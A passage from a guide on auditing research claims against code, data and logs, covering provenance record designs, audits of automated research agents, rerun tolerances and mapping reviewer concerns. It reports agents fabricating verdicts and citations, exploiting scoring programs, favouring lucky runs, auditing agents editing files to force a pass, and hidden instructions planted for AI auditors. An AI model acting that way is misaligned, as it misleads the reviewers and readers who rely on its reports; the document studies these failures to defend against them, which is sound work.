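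The better argument for tracing claims early is that some evidence doesn't last. Chen and colleagues left more than a quarter of the claims they checked unsettled for lack of code. Researchers can't later recover a deleted checkpoint, or the replies of a judge model that its developer has since replaced. Tracing a claim after the fact also risks false matches. Someone who searches a few hundred log files for "94" will probably find it, whether or not the run it appears in produced the number in the abstract.

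A weakness of early tracing is that the writer chooses the evidence. An author or agent who wants to keep a sentence can tag it with the nearest log line that seems to fit. Someone who reconstructs the link without seeing the tags has no such stake. Reconstruction is also the only option for the many papers that come without records. LEDGER, a 2026 system, uses recorded agent sessions to build a map from claims to evidence. The map is intended as an aid for human reviewers, and the system keeps the raw records alongside it. Authors should trace early, and a second person should then reconstruct a few of the links from the files alone.

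### Three designs for shared records

Run r042 makes sense to the team that created it, but another lab will have different field names and folders. General formats solve part of this problem. PROV-O, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes which activity produced a file, what inputs it used and who was responsible. RO-Crate packages research files together with machine-readable descriptions of them. Neither was designed specifically to show whether a sentence in a paper has support.

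Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, want research agents to record this directly. Most tools for monitoring agents log each call to a model or program, and a run of several hours can contain hundreds of them. Yin and colleagues would give every draft, table, log and claim its own identifier, and log each step that turns one into another. In their example, an agent claims a 4.2-point gain in accuracy that the experiment log doesn't bear out. Six linked records capture the problem:

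1. The experiment log, with its hash.
2. The draft of the paper.
3. The step that extracted the claim from the draft.
4. The claim, with a pointer to the row and value it relies on.
5. The step that checked the claim against the log.
6. The verdict "unsupported", with both values.

A reviewer could then list every unsupported claim in the final draft without reading through the hundreds of calls. The log is append-only, so a correction adds a new record and leaves the old claim visible. Finished records can be exported to PROV-O or RO-Crate.

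*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) instead gives a commercial chatbot instructions that require a paper's owner to approve the work at eight points: scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, disagreements with an AI reviewer, each section and final release. Its evidence schema separates claims that rest on literature from claims that rest on artifacts. Each reported number needs a link to approved evidence, which for a computational result means the code version, data hash, seed, environment, settings, logs and outputs.

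Jha and colleagues have mainly tested the citations. They gave two commercial models writing tasks that pushed them to cite more than the available sources could support. Without Paper Pilot's rules, the models invented up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out a gap. With the rules, they invented none and marked the gaps with placeholders. The researchers checked citations against a public database of papers, so the results didn't depend on a judge model's opinion. They have only preliminary results for links between numbers and runs, which matter more for C2. The approval points also depend on a chatbot following its instructions and an owner reading before approving.

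*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different failure, in which someone edits a claim after someone else has approved it, and the evidence and approval still refer to the old wording. C2 would have this problem if a late edit changed "refuses 94% of these prompts" to "refuses 94% of harmful requests", even though every file would still be genuine.

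The PAC-2026 protocol checks six things about the exact version about to be published: its evidence, its runs and artifacts, the disclosure of its measurements, a person's authorisation, the match between the approved text and what readers see, and the handling of later corrections. Each check ends in a pass, a specific counterexample or a finding that nobody can verify the point. Anything but a pass blocks publication. If all six pass, the protocol issues a permit to publish once, and any edit that changes the meaning requires a new permit.

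Tiltack and colleagues tested the rules with ten formal models. They found no violations in 110,764 permitted states and detected the faults in all 76 deliberately unsafe setups. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but it can't show that a journal could work with them or that people would fill in the records truthfully.

| Design | Built or tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | A record format, with worked examples and sample queries | Adoption by conferences, benchmarks and tool builders |
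| Jha and colleagues | Instructions for chatbots, a demonstration and a test of citations | A full test of links between numbers and runs on real data |
| Tiltack and colleagues | A machine-checkable specification, formal models and in-house comparisons | A complete working system, independent implementations and use in the field |

A team with a deadline would get most of the benefit from the minimum version that Yin and colleagues suggest. It consists of stable identifiers, a log of each transformation, scores attached to what they measure, explicit links from claims to evidence, and a record of human interventions and discarded candidates. The C2 record already has most of these.

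### What tracing costs

ScientistOne's papers contain 639 numbers, or about 43 per paper. At five minutes per number, linking one paper's numbers by hand would take about three and a half hours, and authors would have to repeat much of that work after every rerun. Generated tables avoid most of it because one run usually produces many numbers. One record per run and one row for each table or headline claim is a sensible level of detail. Tiltack and colleagues likewise don't require a permit for every sentence.

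Setting up the scripts takes longer than using them. *Tips*, a secartifacts guide for authors, warns against making people enter the same setting in several places because this leads to mistakes. For 2026, IEEE S&P offered authors a script that prompts them for information about the artifact and writes their answers to a standard file.

Model checkpoints take far more storage than text. C2's 1,520 responses, at 3,000 characters each, take up about 5 megabytes. A checkpoint with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the pair needs 28. Both fit on Zenodo, a free archive that PoPETs recommends for files of up to 50 gigabytes. Developers who won't release a model can at least publish its hash, so that an auditor with private access can later confirm that it is the same model.

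C2's prompts are public, but the original model answered 221 of them and the trained model answered 46, and those responses may contain instructions too hazardous to post online. Authors can withhold the text of those 267 responses and still publish the prompt identifiers, verdicts and hashes for all 1,520. If the prompts are secret too, as in C1, authors should add a random string to each one before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who guesses a prompt can use the hash to confirm the guess.

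Conferences differ on whether they accommodate withheld material. USENIX recommends a restricted-access archive for the sensitive part and requires a public one for the rest. Authors who also restrict harmless files lose their acceptance. Artifacts that can't become public are still eligible for USENIX's Functional and Reproduced badges. IEEE S&P's 2027 committee will not evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never be public, which could rule out C1's 2,400 private prompts.

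### Records that an agent could invent

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but not that an experiment produced it. An agent that makes up 760 verdicts can also make up the responses, the start time and the run identifier, and all the fields in the C2 record would still agree. The fake model reply in Yang and colleagues' study was a smaller fabrication of this kind.

ScientistOne is partly exposed to the same problem because the agent that develops the solution also keeps the experimental log that the verifier later relies on. The headline scores are safer because a separate evaluator calculates them.

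The remedy is a launcher that the agent can't modify, which should start each run, compute the hashes and write the log to storage that the agent can read but not change. For hosted models, the provider's billing records are an easy cross-check, since 1,520 judgements should produce at least 1,520 calls. *Tips* adds a requirement that applies to people as much as to agents. Authors must document their scripts well enough for others to confirm that the scripts correspond to the claims, because "merely producing the right output is not enough". For example, anyone who reads a script that simulates its verdicts can see that it never calls a judge.

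## Checking a paper against its code, data and logs

An auditor starts from the finished paper and works back to its artifacts. The auditor could be an artifact committee member, a reviewer, a rival team or a language model that can run code. Good trace records make the audit much faster, but the auditor has to allow for mistakes in them as well as in the paper.

### Six steps from paper to verdict

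The steps below use C2, the claim that training raised the refusal rate from 71% to 94%.

1. Extract the claims. The auditor lists them before opening the repository, so that the list doesn't shrink to whatever the code happens to support. C2 goes on the list as the two rates and the effect of the training. A claim that isn't on the list never gets checked.
2. Read the code against the method. Does the script send every answer to the judge model, with the rubric from the paper, for all 760 prompts? Reading finds simulated verdicts, missing experiments and loops that stop early. It can't show that this version of the code produced the published numbers.
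3. Compare the reported numbers with the stored logs. The score file should contain 714 refusals in 760 rows. This catches typing errors, outdated tables, dropped rows and numbers from the wrong run, but an invented log will agree with the paper perfectly.
4. Rerun what is affordable. Recalculating the rates from saved scores takes minutes, and generating new responses takes a few hours. New responses are the best test of whether the logs are genuine. They can't reveal a bad rubric, because the rerun uses the same one.
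5. Resolve the references. Looking up each entry in a scholarly database exposes invented papers and wrong authors. The auditor still has to read a real paper to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.
6. Record a verdict for each claim, along with the file, line or run behind it.

For the last step, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, use four verdicts that work well in general. A claim is Supported if the evidence is sufficient and Flawed if it contains an error that no explanation from the authors could repair. It is Questioned if the authors might be able to resolve the doubt, and Unverified if there is too little evidence to decide. With invented rerun results, the record for C2 might look like this:

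| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The original model refused 71% | 539 of 760 in the score file; 70.1% with new responses | Supported |
| The trained model refused 94% | 714 of 760 in the score file; 93.2% with new responses | Supported |
| The training caused the difference | Nobody retrained the model, and the run records don't list the standing instructions each model received | Unverified |

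Without artifacts, the auditor has to skip steps 2 to 4 and can check only the paper's arithmetic, contradictions between its sections, and its references. The auditor will then mark most empirical claims Unverified, which is the right verdict and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

### An audit of interpretability research

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report the test closest to AI safety research. They built MechEvalAgent, a set of auditing agents that run on Anthropic's Claude Code, and applied it to research in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to explain a model's behaviour by finding the circuit, meaning the internal parts that produce it.

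The sample had 30 research outputs. Ten were the repositories behind papers by people. An AI agent produced the other 20: ten attempts to replicate a known finding, and ten studies of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. MechEvalAgent went through a checklist of up to 23 pass-or-fail items for each output, in three groups:

- Coherence: whether the conclusions match the results, the code follows the plan, and the report gives some measure of uncertainty.
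- Reproducibility: whether the code runs and computes what it should, and whether a second agent gets the same results. That agent sees the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. The tolerance is 5%.
- Generalizability: whether the finding holds for a new model or a new example.

More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. All 20 of the agent's outputs failed the item on statistical uncertainty, compared with four of the ten produced by people.

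One case shows why an auditor needs both the code and a rerun. The research agent had studied how a model completes acronyms, and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the full model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three of its runs. The code showed that the results differed because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention. The human judge who examined the same output didn't notice the problem.

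Other problems were visible without running any code. In one replication, the agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. In another study, removing the supposedly important circuit affected the model only 0.73 times as much as removing random parts. Among the repositories written by people, one contained no code for two sets of experiments in the paper, and another had a notebook that wouldn't open because of missing brackets.

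### How much to make of MechEvalAgent's scores

MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems (77%) that human judges found using the same checklist, and raised 51 more. It agreed with the judges on more than 80% of items, but agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could see only the report, or could read the code but not run it.

The 80% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. Thirty outputs with up to 23 items each give around 600 verdicts. If each of the 87 problems is one failed item, a tool that passed every item would have agreed with the judges about 85% of the time. The share of problems caught is more informative, because such a tool would have caught none.

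The fall to 45% may also partly reflect the checklist's format. Bai and colleagues found that the restricted versions marked too many items as failed, especially those about whether a finding generalizes. The checklist offered only pass and fail, so a tool that couldn't test an item had no suitable answer. With an Unverified option, the restricted versions might have made fewer errors and left more items undecided. Execution clearly helps, but the experiment can't separate its benefit from the effect of forcing a verdict.

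Three of the paper's authors judged the outputs, with only one judge per output, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. Nobody outside the team decided whether the 51 extra problems were real. The judges rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were rating their own tool. One judge wrongly criticised an agent for switching models without justification, when the code showed that it switched only because the first model had failed to load. A judge did notice that a reported average of +0.13 came from a single task, which MechEvalAgent had missed.

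An auditor would also question the total of 51, because averages in an appendix imply a total of about 137. The appendix lists the average number of problems per project that only the tool found: 1.57 in coherence, 2.83 in reproducibility and 0.17 in generalizability, across 30 projects. The two counts may treat repeated runs differently, but a reader can't tell from the totals.

The scoring rule makes failures more common. MechEvalAgent assessed every output three times, and an item failed if any of the three runs failed it. Suppose a run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, independently of the others. Across ten reproducibility items, the chance that a flawless output fails at least one is

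1 − 0.95^(3 × 10) ≈ 79%

If an item fails only when at least two of the three runs fail it, the chance drops to about 7%. Bai and colleagues tried this majority rule too, and agreement with the judges rose to 89.4%.

Some of the items are also minor. One item fails a block of code if it repeats another block, and the tool and the judges agreed on that item only 30–40% of the time. Another item requires code to run without errors. Research agents often hit an error early and correct it in the next block, so an output may fail this item even if its final code works. The figure of more than 90% is therefore not the share of findings that failed to reproduce.

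The generalizability items, by contrast, are very lenient. The auditing agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one successful example is enough for a pass.

### Seventy-five papers from five systems

Meng and colleagues audited a larger but narrower sample. They had five automated research systems, including their own ScientistOne, write 15 papers each on five optimisation problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. Each problem comes with an official program that scores a solution, which makes reruns straightforward. The audit consists of four checks:

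- Scores: run the submitted solution through the official program and compare the result with the paper.
- Rules: ask a language model five times whether the solution breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program, and go with the majority.
- References: look up every entry in several scholarly databases.
- Method: have a language model judge whether the paper describes the algorithm in the code, again by majority vote.

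The score check leaves out one of the five problems, because its score depends partly on the speed of the hardware.

| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
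| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

DeepScientist's row is a good reason to do all the checks. The scores in its papers were nearly always right, but two thirds of the papers described an algorithm that wasn't in the code, and a fifth of their references didn't exist. Similarly, one AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within 3% of the rerun, but described a fast approximate cost model and a special encoding for conflicts, neither of which was in the code.

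The score failures have several causes. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted solution scored 22.79. The higher score came from a different version of the program, which the system had tested in a later experiment. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of about 1.5 million on a problem scored from 0 to 1. The system had invented its own measure and used it for the baseline comparison too, so the paper was internally consistent.

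Other failures came from the conditions of the rerun. Some AutoResearchClaw solutions crashed because they needed helper files that the audit didn't include. For two AI Scientist-v2 papers, a setting in the audit's environment switched off a tuning step, which in one case lowered the score from 26.26 to 22.34. An outsider still couldn't reproduce these results from the submitted files, but they weren't misreported. An audit should therefore record why a rerun failed.

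Meng and colleagues had to adapt the other four systems to problems they weren't designed for. They warn that this mismatch explains most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations and part of its low method score, so readers shouldn't compare it with the other systems on these two checks. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references are the same entry repeated in three papers, and that entry gives a real paper the wrong title.

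The team that built ScientistOne, the winning system, also designed the audit, and the system's writing stage checks for several of the same problems. This doesn't make the results false, and people reviewed every failure on the first three checks. But nobody measured how many problems the audit missed, and the paper includes a miss that favoured ScientistOne. On one problem, three systems independently found the same exploit, moving values between columns to raise the score without solving the task. Of the five votes on each solution, a majority flagged AI-Researcher's, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's. ScientistOne's row therefore shows zero even though the code for one of its papers contains the exploit, which Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

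Majority voting can miss real violations, the opposite weakness to MechEvalAgent's rule. If each of five votes has a 40% chance of catching a violation, roughly the rate here, a majority will catch it 32% of the time, while at least one vote will flag it 92% of the time. A sensible compromise is to have a person review any paper with at least one flag and make the decision. For AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and ScientistOne together, that person would have had to review five more papers.

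The four checks don't cover a paper's conclusions. If the refusal paper had passed all of them, a reader would know that its 94% came from the code, that its description of the method was accurate and that its references existed, but not whether the model is safe to release.

### Getting from a successful run to evidence

An auditor can only rerun code that works. Heye and colleagues tested how far language models can help check whether a paper's code runs. Their toolkit first estimates from the paper's text whether the artifact will run, then has an agent try to set it up in a container. A separate stage looks for common flaws in method. The test used security papers from a survey by Olszewski and colleagues, who had spent over eight person-years checking them by hand.

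Heye and colleagues report that the first two stages together correctly classified 72% of 126 artifacts as running or not running. However, 74% of those artifacts didn't run, so answering "doesn't run" every time would have been slightly more accurate. The first stage is meant to discard hopeless cases, but its results imply that it discarded only 6 of 130 papers, including three whose code did run.

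The setup agent was more useful. It prepared working containers for 23 (28%) of the 82 artifacts that had run for the human team, which would save a committee some tedious work. It also reported success for 46 artifacts that hadn't run for the human team, and some of these may be real repairs. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model now well behind the best ones, so newer agents would probably set up many more.

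FactReview also checks whether a successful run is evidence for a particular claim. Two earlier benchmarks, CORE-Bench and PaperBench, test whether agents can reproduce research, and CORE-Bench gives them the original code and data. Yue and colleagues point out that a successful reproduction doesn't establish which individual claims it supports. In their system, a run counts as evidence for a claim only if three things match the setting in the paper: the dataset and the part of it used, the metric and how the code computes it, and the model under test. For C2, a run on a later checkpoint or with a new judge would fail this test, even if it returned exactly 94%.

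Few runs got that far. Of the 300 papers in the evaluation, 28 had code. The number then fell at every stage:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code available | 28 |
| Resources found and environment working | 19 |
| At least one experiment finished | 14 |
| Target number recovered | 11 |
| Result matched the setting of a claim | 8 |

FactReview's headline results therefore come mainly from reading rather than running code. It labelled 6.8% of problematic claims as Supported, compared with 15.3% for OpenAI's Codex under the same instructions and budget. It was also more cautious with sound claims, recognising 77.6% of them to Codex's 81.7%. With a more lenient threshold, it did better than Codex on both measures, at 10.4% and 84.7%. On the 28 papers with code, switching off execution raised the share of problematic claims labelled Supported from 6.5% to 8.0%, a difference of about eight claims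 out of 510.

The comparison partly favours FactReview, because its pipeline drafted the reference claims, which human annotators then corrected and extended. If another system worded a claim differently, the claim might not match and would count as Unverified. Such mismatches can't explain FactReview's lower rate of false support, since an unmatched claim can't be falsely supported and the two systems were about equally good at extracting claims. The mismatches could have improved FactReview's other scores relative to the other system's.

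Yue and colleagues kept the claims and evidence the same but used a language model in place of the short program that applied the rules for the final verdict. False support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, even though the model had the complete rules. Auditors can use language models to gather and weigh evidence, but should use ordinary software to apply fixed rules.

Running the code helped FactReview check a paper about a system that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran the same scene with the instruction "university campus" and then with "industrial district". Both times, the code chose identical descriptions from a predefined list and sent them to the program that draws the scene. The images alone might not have revealed this. FactReview and Codex both labelled the claim about text control Questioned.

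Ten graduate students also reviewed papers with and without a FactReview report. They found 5.6 of the known problems per paper in 96 minutes on their own, and 9.4 in 25 minutes with the report. The list of known problems started from FactReview's claims, so a problem that only a person would notice may not have counted. The time saving is harder to dismiss, though it depends on how thoroughly the students checked the reports. Model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and the average total cost was $14.40 for papers with a completed experiment.

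### How close a rerun has to be

All of these audits need a tolerance. The 5% rule was already a poor fit for C2, and the result of applying any fixed percentage also depends on whether a paper reports refusals or compliance. If a paper reports a refusal rate of 94% and a rerun gives 92%, the difference is well within 5%. But if the paper had reported the same result as 6% compliance, the rerun would give 8%, which is a third higher. Tolerances for rates should therefore be in percentage points.

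The size should depend on what the auditor repeats. Recalculating a rate from saved scores involves no chance at all, so the tolerance is zero. Generating new responses brings in random sampling, and retraining also brings in differences between random seeds. For retraining, the auditor needs to know how much the authors' own results varied. If the authors ran k seeds with a standard deviation of s, and the auditor averages n new runs, a reasonable 95% tolerance is

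tolerance = t × s × √(1/k + 1/n)

Here t accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from only a few runs. It is 2.78 for five seeds and 4.30 for three. The formula assumes that results are roughly normally distributed and that both teams' runs vary equally.

Suppose the authors trained the model with five seeds and got refusal rates of 91.5%, 93.0%, 94.0%, 95.5% and 96.0%. The mean is 94.0% and the sample standard deviation is 1.84 percentage points.

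| Authors' runs | Auditor's runs | Tolerance | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5.6 points | 88.4% to 99.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 points | 90.8% to 97.2% |
| 3, with the same s | 1 | 9.1 points | 84.9% to 100% |

A single rerun at 90% would be acceptable, but an average of 90% over five reruns would not. The last row shows the drawback of reporting only three seeds. If a paper reports only one seed, the auditor can't calculate a tolerance for retraining and has to run several seeds before calling a difference a failure.

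Meng and colleagues use a similar rule. They run the scoring program five times and allow a difference of three standard deviations, or 1% if that is larger. A multiplier of three is about right for five runs, since the formula above gives 3.04, but it would be too strict for three runs, where the formula gives almost 5. Their standard deviation measures only how much the score of a finished solution varies between runs of the scoring program. A system that had to find the solution again might get a very different score.

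In MechEvalAgent's acronym case, the gap between 0.66 and 0.72 is about 9%, which exceeds the 5% tolerance. But if the metric is a single correlation across examples, 20 examples give it a standard error of about 0.13, so the two values don't conflict. The real fault was that the paper didn't disclose its choice of the first 20 examples. An evaluator could separate the two issues by running the code as released to check the number, and then as the paper describes it to check the description.

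A generous tolerance can also hide differences that consistently favor the paper. Meng and colleagues found 13 cases in which the paper and the rerun used the same measure but got different values. Nine of the differences were under 5%, small enough to pass under many rules, and in all nine the paper's value was better. By chance, this would happen 1 time in 512. More likely, the systems tended to report their luckiest runs. An auditor who checks several numbers should therefore record the direction of each difference, including those within the tolerance.

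The tolerance has to be small compared with the claim. A method whose results vary by 10 points between seeds would get a tolerance of 30 points under the formula, so almost any rerun would count as confirming a 23-point gain. In that case, the proper verdict is that the paper has too few runs to support the claim.

### Risks to the auditor and to the verdict

Running an artifact means running a stranger's code, which can be unsafe. Scanners flagged unsafe data loading, the most common warning, in 611 of the 1,388 security artifacts that Rani and Rossow examined. Some common file formats for saved models can contain commands that run when the file is opened, so just loading a checkpoint can run malicious code. In 400 artifacts, the scanners flagged code that might let an attacker use an input to run operating system commands. Many of the flagged problems would be harmless in practice, but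 an auditor doesn't know in advance which ones.

The usual precaution is to run the code in a disposable container with no passwords, access keys or private files. The container should have no internet connection, except to a hosted judge model if the experiment needs one. Heye and colleagues add that giving a container access to a graphics card may create further risks, and most safety experiments need a graphics card.

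An AI auditor reads the artifact as well as running it, so an author could also hide an instruction in a README file or a code comment telling the auditor to record a pass. Bai and colleagues note that authors have already hidden prompts in papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers. Heye and colleagues expect sandboxing and expert assessment to make the effect of such instructions in an artifact negligible. Sandboxing protects the computer but doesn't stop a hidden instruction from changing the verdict, so that protection depends on an expert who looks at the evidence and not just the agent's summary.

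Auditing agents also cause problems even when no one is attacking them. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although it was instructed not to. It also altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, or ran selected functions instead of the whole script. Heye and colleagues' setup agent once proposed commenting out an entire program, which would have finished without an error only because none of its code would run.

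Stricter instructions reduced these problems in both projects, but technical limits are more reliable. The auditor can keep the original files read-only, give the agent a copy, and compare the two afterwards. FactReview allows repairs to software versions, file paths and launch settings, but not to the model, data or evaluation. The agent gets at most three rounds of repairs, and the system saves every change. Across 56 planned experiments, these repairs raised the number of usable results from 24 to 36, so banning all repairs would have lost a third of the usable results.

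An agent could also invent the rerun. Bai and colleagues withhold the published results, so the agent has no published number to match. For C2, the agent should receive the code and the prompts but not the 94%, and a separate program should compare its result with that figure. The protected launcher that guards against invented experiments also works for reruns, since it records whether a model produced 760 new responses.

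These precautions don't measure how many problems an auditor misses. One way to estimate that is to have a colleague introduce ten errors into a copy of the repository before the audit, choosing kinds that matter, such as a dropped row, a hardcoded score or a swapped checkpoint. If the auditor finds only six, a clean report on the real repository deserves correspondingly less confidence.

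## Mapping reviewer concerns to evidence

An audit can confirm that 714 of 760 responses were counted as refusals without showing whether the judge model classified them correctly, or whether the trained model now refuses harmless questions too. Reviewers ask about such things, and authors usually have only a short period to respond before the decision. They can use that time better with a concern map, which is a table listing each concern, the claim it affects, the evidence that answers it and what the authors changed in the paper.

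### From reviews to a table

1. Split each review into single concerns. "The judge is unvalidated and the prompt set looks small" is two concerns, and a reply to one of them can easily pass for a reply to both.
2. Tie each concern to a numbered claim in the inventory. If none fits, the concern may be about novelty or presentation, or the authors may have left a claim off the list.
3. Check the concern against the paper, because the reviewer may have misread it.
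4. Decide whether the evidence exists, needs a new run or cannot be had.
5. Answer by pointing to the evidence, adding it, narrowing the claim or conceding the point.
6. Record the old wording, the new wording and every place where the authors changed it.

Language models can split reviews into separate concerns, but small ones miss some. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) compared several extraction tools on real reviews. The model they adopted, partly because it is cheap to run, found only 59% of the statements in a reference list. Authors who use such a tool should check the finished map against the reviews sentence by sentence.

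In the fourth step, "cannot be had" includes evidence that nobody can produce before the deadline. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) describes a submission with split reviews, where the two negative reviewers asked for specific experiments after the response period ended. A fellow reviewer thought the suggestions had merit but came too late to be fair. If the map includes the date of each request, the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, can tell a late request from one the authors ignored.

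### Four concerns about C2

The map below covers C2, the claim that training raised the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. The concerns and results are invented, but they fit the trace record for C2.

| Concern | Evidence | Answer | Change in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the judge model's errors | Needs new human labels for saved responses | Add it | Corrected rates of 69% and 90% appear beside the judge's 71% and 94% |
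| The prompt set may be too small | Exists: 760 prompts, one response each | Point to it | The abstract gives the number of prompts |
| The trained model may refuse harmless questions | Needs a new run | Concede | The abstract reports that refusals of harmless questions rose from 3% to 19% |
| The deployed model may be a different version | Cannot be had | Narrow the claim | The claim covers only the two tested checkpoints |

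For the judge's errors, the authors don't need to run either model again. Two people label 150 randomly chosen "refusals" from each model, along with all 267 responses that the judge counted as answers. In each group of 150, they find 6 responses that actually answered the request. They also find that 5 of the original model's 221 "answers" and 1 of the trained model's 46 were refusals. The corrected rate for the trained model is

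(714 × 144/150 + 1) / 760 ≈ 90.3%

and the same calculation gives 68.7% for the original. The difference shrinks from 23.0 to 21.6 points. Its margin of error grows from about 3.7 points to about 5, because the labels cover only a sample of the refusals. The training still goes with a large increase, and at a minute per response each person needs less than ten hours.

The trace record resolves the concern about size unless the 760 prompts are really 190 prompts, each worded four ways. In that case, the authors would have to recalculate the interval by resampling whole groups of paraphrases.

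The over-refusal test uses 400 harmless questions about chemistry and biology. The original model refuses 12 and the trained model refuses 76. C2 is still true, but part of the increase may come from general caution about the topic. This concession belongs in the abstract because a reader who sees only the 94% would probably credit the training with better judgement.

The last row ends in a narrower claim. The authors know exactly which checkpoints they tested, but the developer has since replaced the version behind its public chatbot, so nobody can test that one. The sentence changes as follows:

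- Before: "Constitutional training raises Frontier-7B's refusal rate on CBRN prompts from 71% to 94%."
- After: "On 760 public CBRN prompts, the checkpoint we tested refused 94% after constitutional training, compared with 71% before it. We did not test the deployed chatbot."

The new wording also drops "raises", which implied a causal link that nobody had tested. The authors have to make the same change in the conclusion, which would otherwise still contain the broader claim.

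*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) provides a real example of a claim that was narrowed in a similar way. Sánchez gave six models 41 questions about financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with those files buried among others. Four of the six models were clearly less accurate when the relevant files were buried. But a review of the grading found that two questions were defective, and without them only two models showed a clear drop. Sánchez reports both counts and no longer relies on the first.

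### When the reviewer is wrong about the paper

If a reviewer's concern rests on a misreading, the response should quote the paper rather than report a new experiment. *Peerispect* (Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian et al., 2026) presents a tool for finding such cases. The tool extracts checkable statements from a review, then retrieves and highlights the most relevant passages in the paper. A language model then labels each statement supported, partially supported, contradicted or undetermined.

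The tool's best accuracy was 90.5% on 500 statements taken from the papers themselves, but only 28.7% on 150 statements from real reviewers. The higher figure is weak evidence, because all 500 statements were supported and a tool that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The lower figure is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels. The results therefore offer users very little reassurance about real reviews, although Ghorbanpour and colleagues say they offer "practical reassurance".

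Peerify is a larger test from an overlapping team, most of whom work at Reviewerly, the company behind Peerispect. It contains 800 reviewer statements about 84 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024. Each statement has one label based on the authors' reply and another based only on the manuscript. Two language models proposed the labels, and a person settled their disagreements.

| Label | Based on the authors' reply | Based on the manuscript |
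|---|---|---|
| Supported | 217 | 207 |
| Partially supported | 310 | 93 |
| Not supported | 189 | 141 |
| Not determined | 84 | 359 |

The two methods gave the same label to only 175 of the 800 statements, or 22%. Two unrelated sets of labels with these totals would agree on about 20%. So an area chair who knows that the authors accepted a criticism has learned almost nothing about whether the manuscript supports it. Authors have an interest in disputing criticism, but they can also confirm things that a reader can't find in the text, such as that they never ran an experiment.

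No model with access to the whole paper correctly labelled more than 38% of 300 hand-labelled statements, and always answering "partially supported" would have scored 36%. But the hand labels were based on the authors' replies, which the models were not given, so the test is partly responsible for the low scores. On the 175 statements where the reply and the manuscript agreed, the best model labelled 54% correctly.

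Authors can still use the retrieved passages and ignore the label. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues examined 150 errors on statements taken from the papers. In 55% of them, the tool had the right passage but rejected the statement over a fine detail, such as an exact count. In another 36%, it had failed to retrieve the passage.

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, fact-check reviews written by a language model. A second model lists every specific fact in a review, such as a number or the name of a baseline, and looks for it in the paper. It counts a statement against the review only if the paper contradicts it, since a missing fact could be in a table that got lost when software converted the paper to text. This avoids penalizing a review for correct facts lost in conversion, but it also means that an invented detail the paper never mentions carries no penalty. One contradiction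 halves the review's score, and two reduce it to zero.

A reviewer can cite a real paper and still raise a bad objection. Vats and colleagues looked up the earlier work named in 14 objections to the novelty of revised papers. All 23 cited papers existed, and the researchers judged every objection valid. In two cases, however, the "earlier work" was a preprint of the paper under review, which authors could point out with a link.

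### Software that checks or drafts the answers

Once a map pairs a claim with its evidence, software can check the pair. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) uses an AI agent to read each pair and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, is missing or is mixed. Any claim not judged supported goes back to the author with a short reason.

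The evaluation used 2,335 claims from three public fact-checking collections, covering general news, climate and science. None came from peer reviews. The agent chose the right relation for 67.6% of the claims, compared with 38.3% for a simple text classifier. Its macro-F1 was 0.601. This score accounts for missed cases and false alarms for each relation, then averages the four relations equally, however rare each one is.

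| Correct relation | Claims | Labelled correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 900 | 605 | 0.725 |
| Contradicts | 622 | 502 | 0.792 |
| Missing evidence | 621 | 428 | 0.599 |
| Mixed evidence | 192 | 44 | 0.289 |

The agent sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that needed the author's attention, a recall of 0.885. It also sent back 295 of the 900 supported claims, which would be a bigger problem in a careful draft. If 90 of a paper's 100 claims had good support, an author could expect about 30 unnecessary warnings and 9 useful ones. The agent was weakest on mixed evidence, and in Peerify the most common verdict from authors' replies was that the reviewer was partly right. A tool with these weaknesses can flag doubtful rows, but it shouldn't decide whether a row is closed.

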